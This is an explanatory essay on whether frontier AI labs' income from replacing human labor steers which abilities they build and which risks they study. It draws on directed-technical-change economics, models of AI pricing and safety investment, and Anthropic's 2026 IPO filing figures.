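# How revenue from replacing labor shapes what frontier AI labs research and which risks they study

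## What it means for an AI lab to earn money by replacing labor

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (which SpaceX owns). Their models answer questions, write text and software, and increasingly work as agents, which are programs that take a goal and carry out many steps on a computer to reach it. Companies otherwise pay people to do much of this work, and the labs now present the world's wages as a potential market. They also sell the same models as a way to speed up science and find cures.

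A lab that earns its money by replacing workers might develop different AI abilities than one that earns it from discoveries. It might also study different dangers, and the public might receive it differently. Or the source of the money may matter very little, because something else drives the research. Before weighing the evidence, it helps to know what the labs charge for.

### How the labs charge

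OpenAI has tried most of the available ways to charge for a model, and its finance chief traced the sequence in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Consumer subscriptions, which came early, charge a fixed fee for a better version of ChatGPT. Workplace subscriptions followed, along with payment by use, in which customers pay for the tokens (fragments of words) that a model reads and writes. Software developers pay by use through an API, which lets their own programs call the model. Large companies usually negotiate enterprise contracts, which can combine staff accounts with payment by use.

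An agent that works all day uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so a lab that charges by use earns more when customers hand over longer tasks. Anthropic earned 80% of its revenue from charging by use in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The company told investors that it wants millions of copies of its model Claude working at once, on assignments that last for weeks. Anthropic therefore has a direct financial interest in how much work Claude takes on, though this doesn't show that the work replaces anyone.

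Advertising gives a lab a different interest from replacing labor, because advertisers pay to reach people whether or not the model has taken over anyone's task. OpenAI supports its free tier with ads and shopping, and Friar's reasoning is that relevant options have value to people who are close to a decision. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic sells no ads. The two labs have broadly similar models and different mixes of income, but comparing them gives only a rough picture because they also differ in many other ways.

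The remaining model, a share in discoveries, is mostly a plan. Friar expected licensing, intellectual property deals and "outcome-based pricing" (the customer pays for a result) to arrive as AI moved into fields like drug discovery. Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever its users invented. Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that such deals were "not something we're doing today" and would be custom agreements with companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that OpenAI could cover a drug company's AI costs and take a royalty on what the company found, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

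The labs have since moved closer to developing drugs themselves. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes research partnerships with six organizations, including Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own drug programs, some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) reports that the company had already bought Coefficient Bio, a stealth startup, and a one-person rare-disease company. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought a company whose agents help pharmaceutical companies manage drug development. It is harder to say whether that purchase is a move into drugs or into replacing labor, because people are employed to manage drug programs.

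Income from discoveries also arrives later than income from coding customers, who pay for tokens in the month they use them. A drug typically takes ten years to get from early discovery to clinical results, according to *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Drug companies pay their partners a little at the start and the rest as a drug advances. AstraZeneca, for example, agreed to pay the Chinese drugmaker CSPC up to $5.33 billion, with $110 million (about 2%) up front.

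### One product, several uses

Labor substitution means using AI to do work that a person would otherwise be paid to do. Augmentation means using it to help a worker do more, or better, while the worker stays in the job. *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, illustrates both with older technologies. Automatic switching replaced telephone switchboard operators. The internet made cited articles much easier to look up, so the blog's author, still in the same job, now checks many more of them. Scientific acceleration means using AI to produce discoveries, such as drugs, materials or proofs, faster than people alone would.

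The same product can involve more than one of these, as a coding agent shows. Anthropic's is Claude Code, which an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug. According to the investment research site Sacra, the agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and produces changes for a person to review.

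Labor substitution occurs if, for example, a software firm with 200 employees finds that 20 of them can do all the work with AI agents, and lets the other 180 go. The numbers come from Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, an interview in which the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards accepts that firms will shrink like this but calls the idea of a permanently idle class "borderline absurd". She also describes a manager whose staff get more done with a chatbot, so the business grows without the manager hiring anyone. This is still substitution, even though nobody loses a job, because the firm would otherwise have paid someone.

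The same agent may have the opposite effect at a firm that has more projects planned than its programmers can build. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Platformer that AI's net effect is to give engineers more to do. If the engineers stay and build more, the agent has augmented them, even if it has automated much of what they did last year. James Manyika of Google said in the same series that it is much easier to automate a task than a job.

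University researchers also use the agent. In Anthropic's *Long-running Claude*, the researcher Siddharth Mishra-Sharma used a Claude model to write a cosmological Boltzmann solver, a program that cosmologists use to model the afterglow of the early universe. He wanted a differentiable version, which also lets a researcher compute how the predictions change when an assumption about the universe changes. In a testimonial on Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, the drug discovery company Xaira credits Claude Code and a separate research product with speeding up its work. Because the testimonial is on a page promoting Anthropic's product, it is poor evidence of how much faster the science went, but it is decent evidence that a drug company buys the coding agent.

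The cosmology case also shows that the categories can overlap. If the scientist would otherwise have hired a programmer to write the solver, the agent both replaced the programmer and sped up the science. If there was no money for a programmer, it replaced nobody. One use can be both substitution and scientific acceleration because substitution and augmentation describe what happens to a worker, whereas acceleration describes what the work produces. The category also depends on how the scientist works with the agent. Mishra-Sharma wrote that many scientists still manage agents through a close back-and-forth, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* reports that newer models let them hand over a high-level goal and leave. The back-and-forth looks like augmentation, while handing over the goal looks more like hiring someone.

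A lab charges for tokens the same way in each of these cases. Its accounts show how much customers use the agent, but not what they would have done without it. Labor-substitution revenue, the money customers pay a lab for work they would otherwise pay people to do, is therefore hard to measure even with all the invoices.

### Three claims about what the money changes

The most direct claim is that revenue from replacing labor changes which abilities the labs build. Friar's account of OpenAI suggests how this could happen, since adoption brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of computing power and research. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) adds that growing adoption brings feedback and a view of demand. Paying customers may therefore steer research both with their money and with information about where the models fall short.

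Economists have made a version of this argument. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) lists misaligned incentives of firms and developers among the reasons why too little investment may go into AI that makes workers more valuable. Daron Acemoglu said more bluntly, at a panel MIT Sloan wrote up, that tech companies' business models "are not really aligned" with helping workers. His judgment is about incentives, which do not always determine what companies do.

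If the claim about abilities is true, labs should spend more on training and testing for work with a large total wage bill than for equally difficult work that few people are paid to do. Their research should shift after their income does, or after they start to expect it to. Research at labs with different mixes of income should become less alike. If a lab kept putting much of its effort into fields that earn it no money while its coding revenue rose sharply, that would be evidence against the claim. The drug programs might be an example, but their size relative to the labs' other work still has to be shown.

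A related claim is that a lab that sells labor has good commercial reasons to study risks that would stop customers from buying, such as agents that make expensive mistakes, leak data or break into systems. It has weaker reasons to study harms to people who are not its customers, such as workers whose wages fall. On a first reading, Anthropic's warnings to investors fit this pattern. According to Franzen, the company says that it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the customer who deployed it, that human reviewers may not keep up with autonomous systems, and that a severe enough incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the same document mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) as ordinary ones.

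A prospectus is a poor guide to a lab's research agenda. It is meant to warn investors about threats to their investment, so it would be full of business risks whatever the company's scientists were working on. Better evidence would come from what the labs publish and test for. If revenue from replacing labor shapes which risks labs study, their work on deployment-stage risk, the harm that appears once people and firms use a released model, should focus on customers' problems and give little attention to lost jobs and income. However, a lab that fears a backlash might pay for research on jobs precisely because it earns money by replacing them. A growing number of such papers would therefore not refute the claim by itself. It would also matter which questions the papers addressed and whether the answers changed anything the lab did.

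One claim is that earning money by replacing workers reduces a lab's public legitimacy, the degree to which people accept that a company may build and sell a technology on its present terms. If so, people would probably judge the same model more harshly as a replacement for staff than as a tool for finding cures, even if they thought it equally dangerous. The labs would probably notice this and talk about cures. Ellis-Taitt points out that Anthropic's stock market filing named the potential to discover cures first among AI's benefits, and that the company announced its own drug programs a day later. She interprets that order as a message. She may be right, but the partnerships had been running for months, and the one-day gap could be a coincidence of scheduling.

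The labs sometimes talk about cures to investors and about wages in public. The filing that put cures first was written for investors, and Edwards says that AI founders themselves talk the loudest in public about a permanent idle class.

### Three other explanations

Even if labs concentrate on the work that businesses pay for, revenue may not be the reason. Code is also attractive because a computer can check it by running tests. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error inside a training environment, a simulated task with an automatic grader. Huxiu's analysis contrasts this with medicine, where AI can shorten the search for a molecule but cannot skip cell and animal experiments, clinical trials or regulatory review. Mishra-Sharma similarly advises scientists that long-running agents suit well-scoped tasks with clear criteria for success, such as converting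 old Fortran programs or debugging code against a version known to work.

Labs also have a reason to pursue coding that doesn't depend on customers buying it, because a model that programs well can speed up their own research. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the motive is commercial, but the revenue does not have to come from replacing workers.

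Labs' work on coding doesn't show whether they favor tasks that are easy to check or tasks with a large wage bill, because coding is both. Tasks with only one of these traits are better evidence. Mathematical proofs are easy to check, but the world spends little on mathematicians, while management is very hard to grade and employers spend heavily on it. If labs advance quickly on proofs and slowly on management, ease of checking explains more than the wage bill does. If they go to great trouble to build graders for well-paid, messy office work, the wage bill starts to look important.

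The choice of product may instead hardly matter, if general models gain all their abilities together. Training a model to write software might also make it better at chemistry, law and planning. A lab that built for coding customers could then end up with much the same model it would have built for biologists. Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, makes this somewhat plausible, because a lot of modern science is programming. Huxiu describes it as carrying over the product logic of Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Claude Science AI workbench* describes an agent that edits its own code to redraw a figure and sets up computing jobs for large analyses.

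The panel at MIT Sloan, by contrast, argued that general-purpose models do not meet the needs of electricians, teachers or plumbers, and that helping such workers requires data from their own fields. This argument is relevant to the claim about abilities but does not test it. A test would compare how fast models improve in fields that bring in money and fields that don't, using tasks that are about equally easy to check. If scores rose at similar rates in both, that would weaken the claim about abilities. The claims about risk and public acceptance could still hold, because a lab with a model that is good at everything can still choose which of its dangers to study and which of its uses to sell.

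Finally, the founders may believe that machines will soon do most intellectual work, and might aim research at that goal and build a business around it. The research and the revenue would then be correlated without one causing the other. Acemoglu and his colleagues name a "pervasive pro-automation ideology" as a problem separate from misaligned incentives. On the MIT Sloan panel, Acemoglu called the ambition to build artificial general intelligence "the enemy of pro-worker AI".

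Founders can also act on their beliefs. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, reports that the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a share with no economic rights. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also by law weigh its stated purpose and the people it affects alongside its shareholders' financial interests. Investors who wanted revenue to guide the company's decisions would have limited means to force this.

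Timing helps somewhat in judging whether belief or revenue shaped a lab's research. Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023, according to Rijo, so money from customers cannot explain what its researchers chose to work on before then. The hope of future revenue could, so the early date of that work does not prove that belief motivated it. Cases where belief and revenue conflict are better evidence, such as when a lab turns down paying work that its founders think harmful, or drops research they care about because customers want something else.

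## Economic theory: why a source of revenue might steer research

Directed technical change is the economic theory that research goes where the expected profit from an invention is largest. This can happen even if inventors aren't greedy, as long as projects with good commercial prospects attract more money, staff and computing power than other projects do.

### The pull of price and the pull of market size

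The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when labor or a material becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, set this pull against another that often works in the opposite direction. In a simple version of the model, an economy makes two goods, and each good needs its own kind of worker and its own machines. Scientists decide which machines to invent, and each scientist has a monopoly on the result. The profit from a new machine is proportional to

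p^(1/β) × L

where p is the price of the good that the machine helps to make, L is the number of workers who can use the machine, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the workers contribute to production compared with the machines. A high price makes the machine more profitable, so research moves toward goods that are scarce. This is the price effect. A large workforce means more users for the machine, so research also moves toward whatever is abundant, which is the market size effect.

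Which of two goods attracts more research depends on how easily buyers can swap one for the other. If they can swap easily, a large supply of one good lowers its price only a little, so research goes to that good because its market is larger. If buyers need both goods in fairly fixed proportions, the scarce one becomes so expensive that inventors work on it instead.

An AI lab sells a replacement for workers rather than machines for them to use, so in its case the model's price is what a customer pays for an hour of some kind of work, and the market size is the number of hours customers buy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies buy 50 million hours of contract review a year at $300 an hour, and 2 billion hours of customer service at $20. Contract review has the higher price, but companies spend more in total on customer service, $40 billion against $15 billion. Based on total spending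 alone, the lab would train its AI models for customer service.

The lab would also care how much progress its computing power produces, and Acemoglu's model includes a term for this. If an hour of computing improved contract review four times as much as customer service, contract review would look more profitable, because four times $15 billion is more than $40 billion. Progress usually gets harder as a project goes on, so the lab would probably work on both, dividing its computing time so that one more hour would add the same expected profit to either project.

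If easy checking speeds up progress, as it may in coding, it also raises the expected profit. Easy checking is therefore part of the theory as well as a rival explanation, which makes the theory harder to test.

Early choices about what to research can also affect later ones. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) describes how past advances in a field can make further advances there easier. For example, a lab that has spent years collecting coding tasks and building graders for them may find coding the best investment even after another field has become a larger market.

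There is decent evidence that research in other industries responds to profit. Acemoglu reanalyzed data from earlier studies of industrial automation, medical research and car engines, and found patterns that fit the theory. AI differs from these fields in an important way, though, because training a model on code may well make it better at chemistry, whereas improving a diesel engine does not help treat cancer.

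### How much of the value a lab can keep

Expected profit can be a poor guide to what an invention is worth to everyone else. Acemoglu points out that in the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, though few people would say supplements were the more important medical advance. Part of the gap between profit and social value comes from appropriability, the share of an invention's value that the inventor can collect as income.

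Nordhaus (2005) concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* that American innovators keep only a minuscule fraction of the social returns from technological progress. A 2004 version of the study put it at about 2.2%. Rivals copy an invention, prices fall, and most of the benefit goes to customers.

An example with illustrative numbers shows why this might matter to a lab. Suppose a lab charges $50,000 a year for an agent that does the work of an employee who costs $100,000. If customers use it in place of 20,000 employees, the lab receives $1 billion a year for work that used to cost $2 billion. Suppose the lab could instead make a discovery worth $20 billion a year to society and keep 3% of that, or $600 million. The discovery is worth ten times as much as the employees' work, but the lab earns less from it. The discovery would have to be worth more than $33 billion a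 year for the lab to earn more from it than from the agent.

Some of the example's assumptions favor the agent. It compares revenue before subtracting the cost of running the agent, and it assumes that the lab can keep charging half the wage. If a rival offers a similar agent at a quarter of the wage, the lab's share falls, as it does for most inventions. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over the whole economy, including labor-saving machines. A patented drug can capture a much larger share than that average. Acemoglu's example is the melanoma drug Yervoy, which Bristol-Myers Squibb sold at $120,000 for a four-dose treatment that extends life by about four months.

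Even so, labor is an easier market for a lab to sell into than discoveries. The customer already has a budget for the work and knows what it costs, so the lab can offer to do it for less. Customers don't have a budget for a material that doesn't exist yet. One way for a lab to raise its share of the value of someone else's discovery would be to charge a royalty, as OpenAI's chief executive has suggested.

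### Whether discoveries are worth more in the first place

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett would object to the $20 billion discovery. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, they argued that research and development explains a fairly modest part of past growth in output per worker, and that the accumulation of equipment and other capital explains more. AI that could do ordinary jobs across the economy would be like adding an enormous number of workers, whereas AI that only did research would speed up one of several sources of growth.

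They also doubted that AI would take over research long before it took over other jobs. Besides reasoning, scientists run experiments, handle equipment and coordinate projects, and a system that could do all of this could probably do most other work too. If they are right, a lab that seeks revenue from replacing labor is also pursuing most of the social value, and revenue and public benefit conflict much less. Both men later co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, so they now have a financial interest in the conclusion.

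Economists disagree about how much AI will raise growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, trace the disagreement to different views of what AI will change. Acemoglu looks at AI that takes over existing tasks, and estimates that it will add at most 0.9% to GDP over ten years. He leaves out large changes to science because he doesn't expect them within the decade. Charles Jones of Stanford looks at AI that produces ideas, and has explored what would follow if it raised growth to about 10% a year. Unlike an extra worker, an idea can be used everywhere at once and can lead to further ideas. Faster discovery could therefore raise the growth rate itself, while taking over a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a time.

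Jones has since become more cautious. In a later model with Christopher Tonetti, tasks depend on one another, so the slowest-improving ones hold back the rest. Output is only 4% higher after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher after 40. By the same logic, even unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which is about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. This lends some support to Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on breadth, because a lab that automated only research would soon be held back by clinical trials and other work that people still do slowly. A lab that automated only office work would face the same problem.

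The argument over social value may matter less than it seems for predicting what labs do. Jones's case for ideas depends on benefits that spread to people who never paid the inventor, and a lab can't collect revenue from those benefits. A lab could therefore choose to automate jobs even if research were worth more to the world. Research into AI itself is an exception, because a lab can keep a better training method secret and use it in its next model.

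### Why companies might automate too much

Appropriability explains why a lab may prefer replacing labor to making discoveries, but not why it would prefer replacing workers to helping them, since it can charge for either. Brynjolfsson (2022) offers some reasons in *The Turing Trap*, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson worries that AI which imitates people will make workers easier to replace. They would then lose bargaining power and later political power, until they could no longer insist on a share of the wealth. They would be trapped because, without power, they would have no way to improve their position.

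He thinks technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate. For a researcher, human performance is a convenient target because it proves the task is possible. For a manager, labor is usually the largest cost, and replacing one task at a time is easier to test than reorganizing the company. Tax law adds to the incentive. Two companies might each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, but the one with a thousand employees also generates payroll and income taxes. In 2021, the top federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

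Brynjolfsson believes that augmentation would create more value than automation in the long run. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all of their work, including herding sheep, making pottery and bloodletting the sick. They would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below modern ones, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. However, a manager can calculate how much an agent that answers customers' emails would save this year, but can only guess at the value of a service that nobody has invented, and competitors may get most of that value.

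Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made a similar case in a 2020 paper on "the wrong kind of AI." They argued that AI could create new tasks for people, for example by helping teachers adapt lessons to each student, but that companies and researchers put too much effort into automation. Acemoglu's later paper gives one reason automation can be profitable but wasteful, which is that a worker's wage can be higher than the value of what they would produce elsewhere. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an employee costs $30 an hour but could produce only $20 an hour elsewhere. A machine that does the job for $25 an hour saves the employer $5, but society spends $25 to free up time worth $20, so it is $5 worse off.

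Acemoglu also mentions that many AI researchers regard matching human performance as the most prestigious kind of advance. This would push them toward automation even in a lab with no revenue.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation". London taxi drivers used to take three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Digital maps replaced that skill and taxi drivers' wages fell, but also let millions of people with ordinary driving skills earn money through services like Uber. In their mathematical model, a job consists of a task that needs a rare skill and one that almost anyone can do. If AI takes over the skilled task, many more people can do the job, and total pay in the industry can rise while inequality falls.

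The result depends heavily on how many workers already have the rare skill. Agrawal and colleagues assume that more than half lack it and have something to gain. Acemoglu had assumed that everyone had it, in which case wages can fall. The hopeful result also requires that some task remain for people, as when digital maps helped Uber drivers because the cars still needed drivers.

*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, is a blunter reply to the report on pro-worker AI by Acemoglu and his colleagues. It objects that their standard would make even tractors suspect, although societies become richer by producing the same goods with less labor. ITIF cites government figures in which about 66% of workers who had lost a job they had held for at least three years had found another, and most of those with new full-time jobs earned at least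 as much as before. But about a third had not found work, and the figures cover job losses of every kind, so they are weak evidence about what happens if AI takes over many occupations at once.

Agrawal and colleagues doubt that automation is bad for most workers, and ITIF thinks the pull of money toward automation research is healthy. Neither reply gives much reason to doubt that this pull exists. A reader could agree with both and still expect labs to spend most of their effort on work that companies already pay for.

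### How a lab that cares about workers would set its prices

The leading labs say that they want to benefit humanity as well as make money. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask how a company that sincerely held both goals would price an AI that replaces workers. They mostly conclude against a high price that slows adoption, which may be surprising because Restrepo also co-wrote the paper on the wrong kind of AI.

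Their company aims for profit, the welfare of households, and a stable labor market. It may value stability because it thinks cutting wages is unfair, or because it wants to avoid public anger. It counts lost wages but ignores the cheaper goods workers can buy, partly because people notice a pay cut more than a fall in prices.

A company that cared only about profit would follow Lerner's rule, a standard result about monopoly pricing. The rule sets the gap between the price P and the marginal cost MC (the cost of producing one more unit), as a share of the price, equal to 1/ε. Here ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a term M that includes the company's other aims:

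(P − MC)/P = M/ε

Suppose that ε is 2 and the marginal cost is $10. A company with M = 1 cares only about profit and charges $20. With M = 0 it would charge $10, the marginal cost. It would charge $13.33 with M = 0.5 and $25 with M = 1.2.

M starts at 1 and falls as the company puts more weight on welfare, because a lower price lets more people benefit from the AI. M rises if the AI competes mainly with poor households and falls if the AI competes mainly with rich ones. Concern for stability always raises M, especially for low-paid work, where losing a given number of dollars is a larger share of someone's income.

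The concerns about inequality and stability weaken as the AI spreads. Profits and the benefits to customers grow with the amount of AI in use, but a 1% increase in supply lowers the affected wages by at most a fraction of 1%. Workers also move to other occupations over time, so there are fewer people to protect.

Lehr and Restrepo applied this to 525 American occupations. For each one, they imagined an AI that could do the work at half the cost of a person, and assumed that 4% of workers leave the occupation each year. They calculated the markup, meaning the percentage added to cost, for companies with different aims.

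| What the company values | Markup at the start | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | about 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | about 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stability | above 32%, most of all for low-paid work | 50% |
| Profit, welfare, equality and stability | 33% for low-paid work, 15% for high-paid work | 20% |

The company that cares only about profit raises its markup over time because it faces less and less competition from human workers. The company with all of the aims charges about as much as the profit-only company at first if it is replacing low-paid workers, but much less later.

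Low prices do so well because a monopolist already keeps its price up by selling less than would be best for society. This protects some workers at customers' expense, and raising the price further would hurt customers more than it would help workers. Inequality matters little in the calculation because low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no wages to lose. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that companies with a lot of market power should not use it, except perhaps in the very short run, and they argue against taxing AI to protect jobs.

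How far this applies to the frontier labs depends on how much they compete. In an extension with several AI companies, competition has already pushed prices toward cost, so further cuts do little good and concerns about workers become the main reason to depart from the most profitable price. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell broadly similar models, so the monopoly version probably doesn't describe them well. The 4% yearly rate at which workers leave an occupation may also be a poor guide if AI is replacing people in many of the occupations they could move to.

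The model leaves out catastrophic risk. Lehr and Restrepo say that their conclusions apply only to AI that is well aligned or too narrow to threaten humanity's survival. A lab that feared disaster might have good reason to limit access regardless of the effect on customers. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, as the paper discloses. An argument against taxes on AI would suit an AI company, although the advice to give up monopoly profits would suit it much less.

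Another extension, more relevant to research, considers AI that creates something people could not make before, such as a new protein. This takes nobody's job, so the worries about wages don't apply. A company with these aims should therefore prefer a dollar of profit from a new product to a dollar from replacing workers, other things being equal. A lab that gave discoveries no more weight than their expected profit justified would be acting as though it put little value on stability.

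### Who has a reason to pay for safety

Revenue might also affect how much a lab spends on making its models safe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency loses its reputation or pays a fine, but the provider loses nothing directly.

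The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, which helps every agency. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies decide whether to pay for more safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. The provider has some reason to invest, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it pays the whole cost of the training and gets only part of the extra value, because it has to bargain with the agencies over it.

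The shortfall can be large. If the agencies also do some training of their own and pay a fixed subscription, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would be best for the industry, where φ is the provider's share of the gains from bargaining and ρ measures how well its general safety training carries over to the agencies' work. If both were 0.5, for illustration, the provider would invest a quarter of the best amount. The agencies would be better off if they all paid the provider to do more, but separate negotiations don't lead to that.

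In Tsoy's model, the provider also invests more in safety when it charges by subscription than when it charges by use. Fees for each token make every extra booking more expensive, so the agencies use the model less and the provider gains less from making it safer. Anthropic earns most of its money from charging by use.

Competition gives the agencies a stronger incentive to spend on safety. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so each one spends more than would maximize the profits of the industry as a whole. They may still spend too little, since this compares their spending only with the level that maximizes industry profit, and the main model's measure of public welfare doesn't directly count harm to customers from accidents. But tough competition can reduce total spending on safety, because the agencies gain less from each improvement.

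Minimum safety standards raise investment in the AI model, although very strict ones could make companies avoid it or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy considers only small, frequent errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that accidents do no direct damage to the provider, which is questionable for a lab whose name customers know. An extension that makes the provider legally liable gives similar results.

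When AI replaces labor, the most important people left out of these incentives may be the workers. If the chatbot replaces the agency's call center staff, their lost wages are not a cost to the agency or the provider, so neither would earn more by studying what happened to them. Fear of a backlash could still give a lab a reason to study this, much like the strategic version of Lehr and Restrepo's concern for stability.

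### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

If expected profit directs research, labs should respond when a field's commercial prospects change, even if its difficulty stays the same. For example, if a large country banned AI from giving legal advice, labs should put less computing power into legal work, though it would be no harder to automate. If drug companies began to offer generous royalties, labs should put more into biology, well before any royalties arrived. A lab that did neither would probably be choosing its research for reasons other than expected profit.

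Theory alone doesn't determine how large these responses would be. Their size depends on how easily customers switch between kinds of work and how much a lab's past progress in a field makes it likely to stay in that field. Acemoglu's estimates for robots, medicines and cars may not apply to AI.

How much revenue steers research also depends on how separate the fields are. The first and most general stage of training uses text on nearly everything, so revenue from customer service can pay for a model that also proves theorems. In that case, revenue would affect the amount of research a lab does more than its direction. The lab would choose the direction mainly in later training, when it decides which tasks the model practices and builds graders for them.

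Almost any project can look like a response to profit, because the lab may expect to profit from it later. Anthropic's drug programs earn little so far, but the company might be expecting royalties, acting on its founders' belief in cures, or looking for good publicity. A lab's statements to investors when it committed the money are better evidence of its motive than its later earnings.

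## Financial records: what labs earn, promise investors and buy

Anthropic gave investors its first detailed public account of its business on October 26, 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. It added third-quarter results a week later. A company that sells shares to the public has to explain how it earns money, how it hopes to earn more, and what could go wrong, and investors can sue if the explanation is false. SpaceX, which owns xAI, made similar disclosures before its listing in June 2026, but Anthropic is the clearer case because SpaceX also has a rocket business.

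### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue over nine months was more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
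|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about 132% | about $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $974 million profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $567 million loss |

Anthropic mainly blamed the third-quarter loss on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under a long contract. A $2 billion charge for its donation matching program added to the loss. Growth slowed for other reasons. Price cuts took about $600 million off revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, and Mowshowitz thinks Claude fell behind. He says people disliked several of Anthropic's models that year, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

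If he is right, customers respond to model quality within months. Sacra likewise describes companies paying both OpenAI and Anthropic and moving work to whichever has the better model for the task. A lab in this position can't ignore its customers' preferences for long. This is probably the simplest way revenue could steer research, and it could happen even if nobody at the lab cares about money for its own sake.

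Most of the money comes from businesses. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue over nine months, though their share fell to 21% in the third quarter.

Customers also increase their spending quickly once they start. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers who were paying a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. They may be handing over longer tasks, giving the tools to more staff, or both.

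None of these figures shows what customers were buying. Anthropic divides its revenue into usage charges, which brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions, which brought in $6.9 billion. This division doesn't distinguish among software, legal work, customer service and science. Sacra notes that Anthropic has no separately disclosed, commercially significant revenue from scientific research. This is only weak evidence that science brings in little so far, because a drug company that uses Claude Code pays for tokens like any other customer.

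Anthropic makes many of its sales through other companies, which makes it even harder to tell how much of its revenue comes from replacing labor. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Other customers are software companies that build Claude into their own products. When a law firm pays one of these companies for contract review, the software company pays Anthropic, but the law firm decides whether it still needs its junior lawyers.

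Some of the revenue may be unrelated to labor or science. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue over nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model.

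The costs are just as hard to break down. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, but that total covers more than answering customers' requests. Outsiders can't tell from it how much computing went into research, let alone into biology or code.

### How to arrive at a market of $30 trillion

A company's addressable market is the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer. In August 2026, two months before the filing, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market exceeded $30 trillion. People who spoke to the Journal said Anthropic reached the figure by considering all the work AI models could complete. Dina (2026) explains in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that this means counting human labor instead of spending on software.

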